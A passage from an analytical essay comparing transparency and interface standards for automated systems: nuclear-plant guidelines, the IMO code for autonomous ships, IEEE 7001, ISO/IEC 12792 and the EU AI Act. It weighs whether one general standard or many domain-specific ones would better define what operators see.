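Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission use interface guidelines called NUREG-0700 when they review the human factors of new reactor designs. As plants became more automated, the staff also needed guidance on displays for automation. *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2010) describes how researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory and the Commission wrote this guidance.

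They first looked for guidance in existing human factors standards but found little in most of them. The exception they name is the Federal Aviation Administration's *Human Factors Design Guide*, whose automation chapter the agency had updated in 2002. They therefore worked mainly from research, including several works on trust and teamwork that later writers on transparency also used.

The resulting guidelines cover seven topics: automation displays, interaction and control, modes, levels of automation, automation that adapts to circumstances, error and failure management, and how these fit into the rest of the control room. The principles behind them come close to listing what a display should show. Operators should be able to follow the automation's goals, status, progress, reasoning and difficulties, and who is responsible for what. They should be able to check its overall status at a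 glance and find more detail when needed. Messages from the automation should reflect their importance, so that minor ones do not intrude.

One guideline requires the interface to show both the automation and the parts of the plant it affects. Its explanation uses a leaking tank, much like the one in the earlier example of an ecological display. When the automation can no longer mask the leak and the level falls, operators need to determine quickly whether the automation or the tank has failed. This is easier if the display shows both.

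This explanation makes the guideline much more useful. A reviewer can simulate a leak and see whether operators find it, even though the guideline does not specify the shape of any symbol. The explanation would also help a reviewer reject a page that showed only the controller's status.

The guidelines are advice for reviewers rather than regulations, and O'Hara and colleagues acknowledged limits in the evidence for them. Many of the studies they relied on had students doing fairly simple tasks on desktop computers. Research on interface design was scarcer than research on trust or levels of automation, and it dealt mostly with general characteristics. They also found that designers had no good method for deciding which kinds of automation to combine.

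### The code for autonomous ships

The newest of these documents is the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that writes safety rules for shipping. The code took effect on 1 July 2026 and is voluntary for now. It covers autonomous and remotely operated functions on cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026).

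The code's section on transparency is a single sentence, which says that designers should maintain transparency in a system's operations and decision-making. The chapter on software adds that relevant staff should have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how its developers built it. The code defines 44 terms, including "situational awareness", but not "transparency".

Other chapters are more helpful. The crew and remote operators should be able to interpret the system's outputs, check its decisions and override it. They should have ample time and enough information to understand the situation before they take over. A remote operator should know which systems they can control, whether the link to the ship is working, and where the ship is being controlled from. Both the ship and the control centre should clearly indicate this location. These requirements are easy to check and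 should help prevent two people from each believing that the other is in charge.

The rules for alerts are more detailed still. The system should alert operators when a ship enters a "fallback state", a safe condition planned in advance for when the ship can no longer operate within its limits. It should also alert them when a critical system exceeds, or is about to exceed, the conditions it was designed for. Where practicable, one situation should produce only one alert. Each alert should contain enough information for the operator to understand the consequences and choose a response. An audible alert should direct the operator to the right display, which should show the cause on request.

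A similar rule for aircraft might have helped the crew of the China Airlines 747, whose autopilot was about to run out of control travel, if the designers had defined that limit as one the system should not approach. The rule about single alerts addresses a problem the 737 MAX crews faced, though it would be hard to follow when one faulty sensor disrupts several instruments.

The code is much less specific about a planned turn, however. Its section on avoiding collisions requires the system to act in good time, assess the risk and avoid creating a new danger, but doesn't list anything the navigator should see. Another section requires a way to access the system's information and analysis "as necessary". A supplier could reasonably claim to comply whether it drew the planned track on the radar picture or put it in a menu.

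The code requires remote operators to take part in testing a system in realistic conditions before it receives its certificates. This is the closest any of these documents comes to requiring a trial with real users. The code sets no pass mark for the tests, so a national authority would have to decide how many misunderstandings to allow.

### The documents compared

The table compares the documents with the six things that a design norm has to settle.

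| | IEEE 7001 | ISO/IEC 12792 | EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | US nuclear guidelines | IMO code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which automation | Any autonomous system | Any AI system | High-risk AI systems | Automation in nuclear plants | Autonomous and remote functions on cargo ships |
| What to show | Kinds of explanation, by level | A list of items that people might disclose | Enough to interpret, monitor and override the system | Goals, status, progress, reasoning, difficulties and responsibilities | Specific alerts, link status and location of control; otherwise "sufficient" information |
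| To whom | Five groups | Many kinds of stakeholder | Deployers and the people who oversee the system | Control-room operators | The master, crew and remote operators |
| When | Before use, on request or continuously, by level | Left to more specific standards | Before and during use | During operation, with messages graded by importance | At specific events for alerts; otherwise "timely" |
| In what form | Mostly open | Example templates for disclosures | Mostly open | General principles | Detailed for alerts, mostly open for the rest |
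| How to check | Whether the feature is present | No test of displays | Legal assessment, with most technical standards unfinished | Review by specialists | Approval by a national authority, after testing that involves operators |

Article 13, ISO/IEC 12792 and most of IEEE 7001 are about disclosure: they help ensure that information exists and reaches someone, often in a manual, a log or a file for auditors. Article 14 covers what an overseer must be able to do, but leaves the display to the provider. Only the nuclear guidelines and parts of the IMO code cover in any detail what an operator should see while the automation is working.

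Disclosure is still worth requiring, since even level 1 for users would have called for telling 737 MAX pilots about MCAS. But a company can disclose a great deal and still give operators a poor display.

### Why the gap remains

Standards writers do not share a vocabulary, which causes confusion but probably isn't the main obstacle to an agreed standard. IEEE defines transparency as a transfer of information, while ISO/IEC defines it as a property of a system. The AI Act requires "sufficient" transparency, and the IMO code does not define the word. However, the most useful requirements for operators, such as the nuclear guideline about the leaking tank and the rule about indicating who controls a ship, do not depend on the word.

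The separation between disciplines and regulators matters more. IEEE 7001 came out of a programme on the ethics of autonomous systems, ISO/IEC 12792 from a committee on AI, and the nuclear guidelines from human factors research. The software chapter of the IMO code refers to several international standards for software and navigation equipment, but not to IEEE 7001 or ISO/IEC 12792. Each group has had to start largely from its own materials. Yet the Brookhaven team also produced mostly general guidelines, even though it worked with a single regulator that employed human factors specialists, so better coordination alone would not have produced a specific standard.

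A shortage of suitable evidence better explains why the standards lack detail. So far, experiments have mostly supported advice about particular tasks. A committee that wanted to require a predicted passing distance on every ship's display could cite one promising experiment with 34 navigators, but that experiment tested layers of information together instead of one item at a time.

But committees sometimes set requirements without waiting for experiments. A controlled trial isn't needed to justify telling a remote operator whether the link to the ship is working. IMO based its new alert rules on an existing standard for alerts on the bridge, and a similar approach could produce other simple requirements. The lack of evidence justifies caution about how much reasoning to display, but it shouldn't prevent committees from requiring an indication that an automatic function has switched itself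 off.

Some of the vagueness is also deliberate. The IMO code is "goal-based" and technology neutral. It sets out what a ship must achieve and lets designers choose how, and one of its stated objectives is to avoid accidental barriers to new technology. IEEE 7001 similarly specifies kinds of transparency and leaves the means to the designer. This is reasonable, because a detailed rule written for today's radar display could force designers to keep a poor layout for decades. But the approach relies on someone also writing more detailed standards, and few have been written for operators' displays. The EU had to postpone its own rules partly because such standards were missing.

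### One general standard or many specific ones?

A single general standard would give designers, buyers and regulators shared terms. It would also spare small industries from writing their own rules and cover new products outside established fields. An AI agent that books travel and edits files has no equivalent of the nuclear regulator to review its screen, so a general standard may be the only one that applies to it.

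A standard that covers every autonomous system has to be vague about most things. Winfield and colleagues write that their definitions had to be general enough for any such system and precise enough for someone to determine whether a feature was present. Members of the working group sometimes could not foresee what people would want transparency for, which made it hard to decide what to require or how to measure it. The engineer who could not judge whether a design met level 1 had the same problem when applying the standard.

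Specific standards avoid much of this because the people who write them know who the operator is and what can go wrong. In ship navigation, for example, they can name the passing distance, put it on the radar picture and test it on navigators. An authority can also enforce the standard by refusing a certificate. However, such standards take years to write and may differ from one another for no good reason. A person who moves between two control rooms could find that the same symbol means "automatic" in one and "fault" in the other.

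A general standard could set the design method, requiring designers to identify the operator, list the decisions that person has to make, justify what the display leaves out, and test it with representative users on failures as well as on normal operation. Specific standards could then set the display's contents, its timing and the test's pass mark for each kind of work. A specific standard for agents that use computers might require a payment request to show the amount and recipient from the website's own record instead of from the agent's description.

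Both general standards allow for this. Winfield and colleagues hoped that IEEE 7001 would lead to a family of standards for fields such as vehicles and healthcare, and ISO/IEC 12792 has a similar aim. But in December 2025, IEEE's page for the standard listed no active projects for the working group that wrote it. Other groups could take up the work, and the maritime authorities have the clearest opportunity. According to SWZ Maritime's *IMO adopts first global code for autonomous ships* (2026), IMO planned to draw up a framework in December 2026 for gathering experience with the voluntary code, and to start work on a mandatory version in 2028. If shipowners and researchers use that time to compare how qualified navigators perform with different displays on the same manoeuvres, including some deliberately unsafe turns, the mandatory code could specify what a navigator should see before a ship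 changes course.
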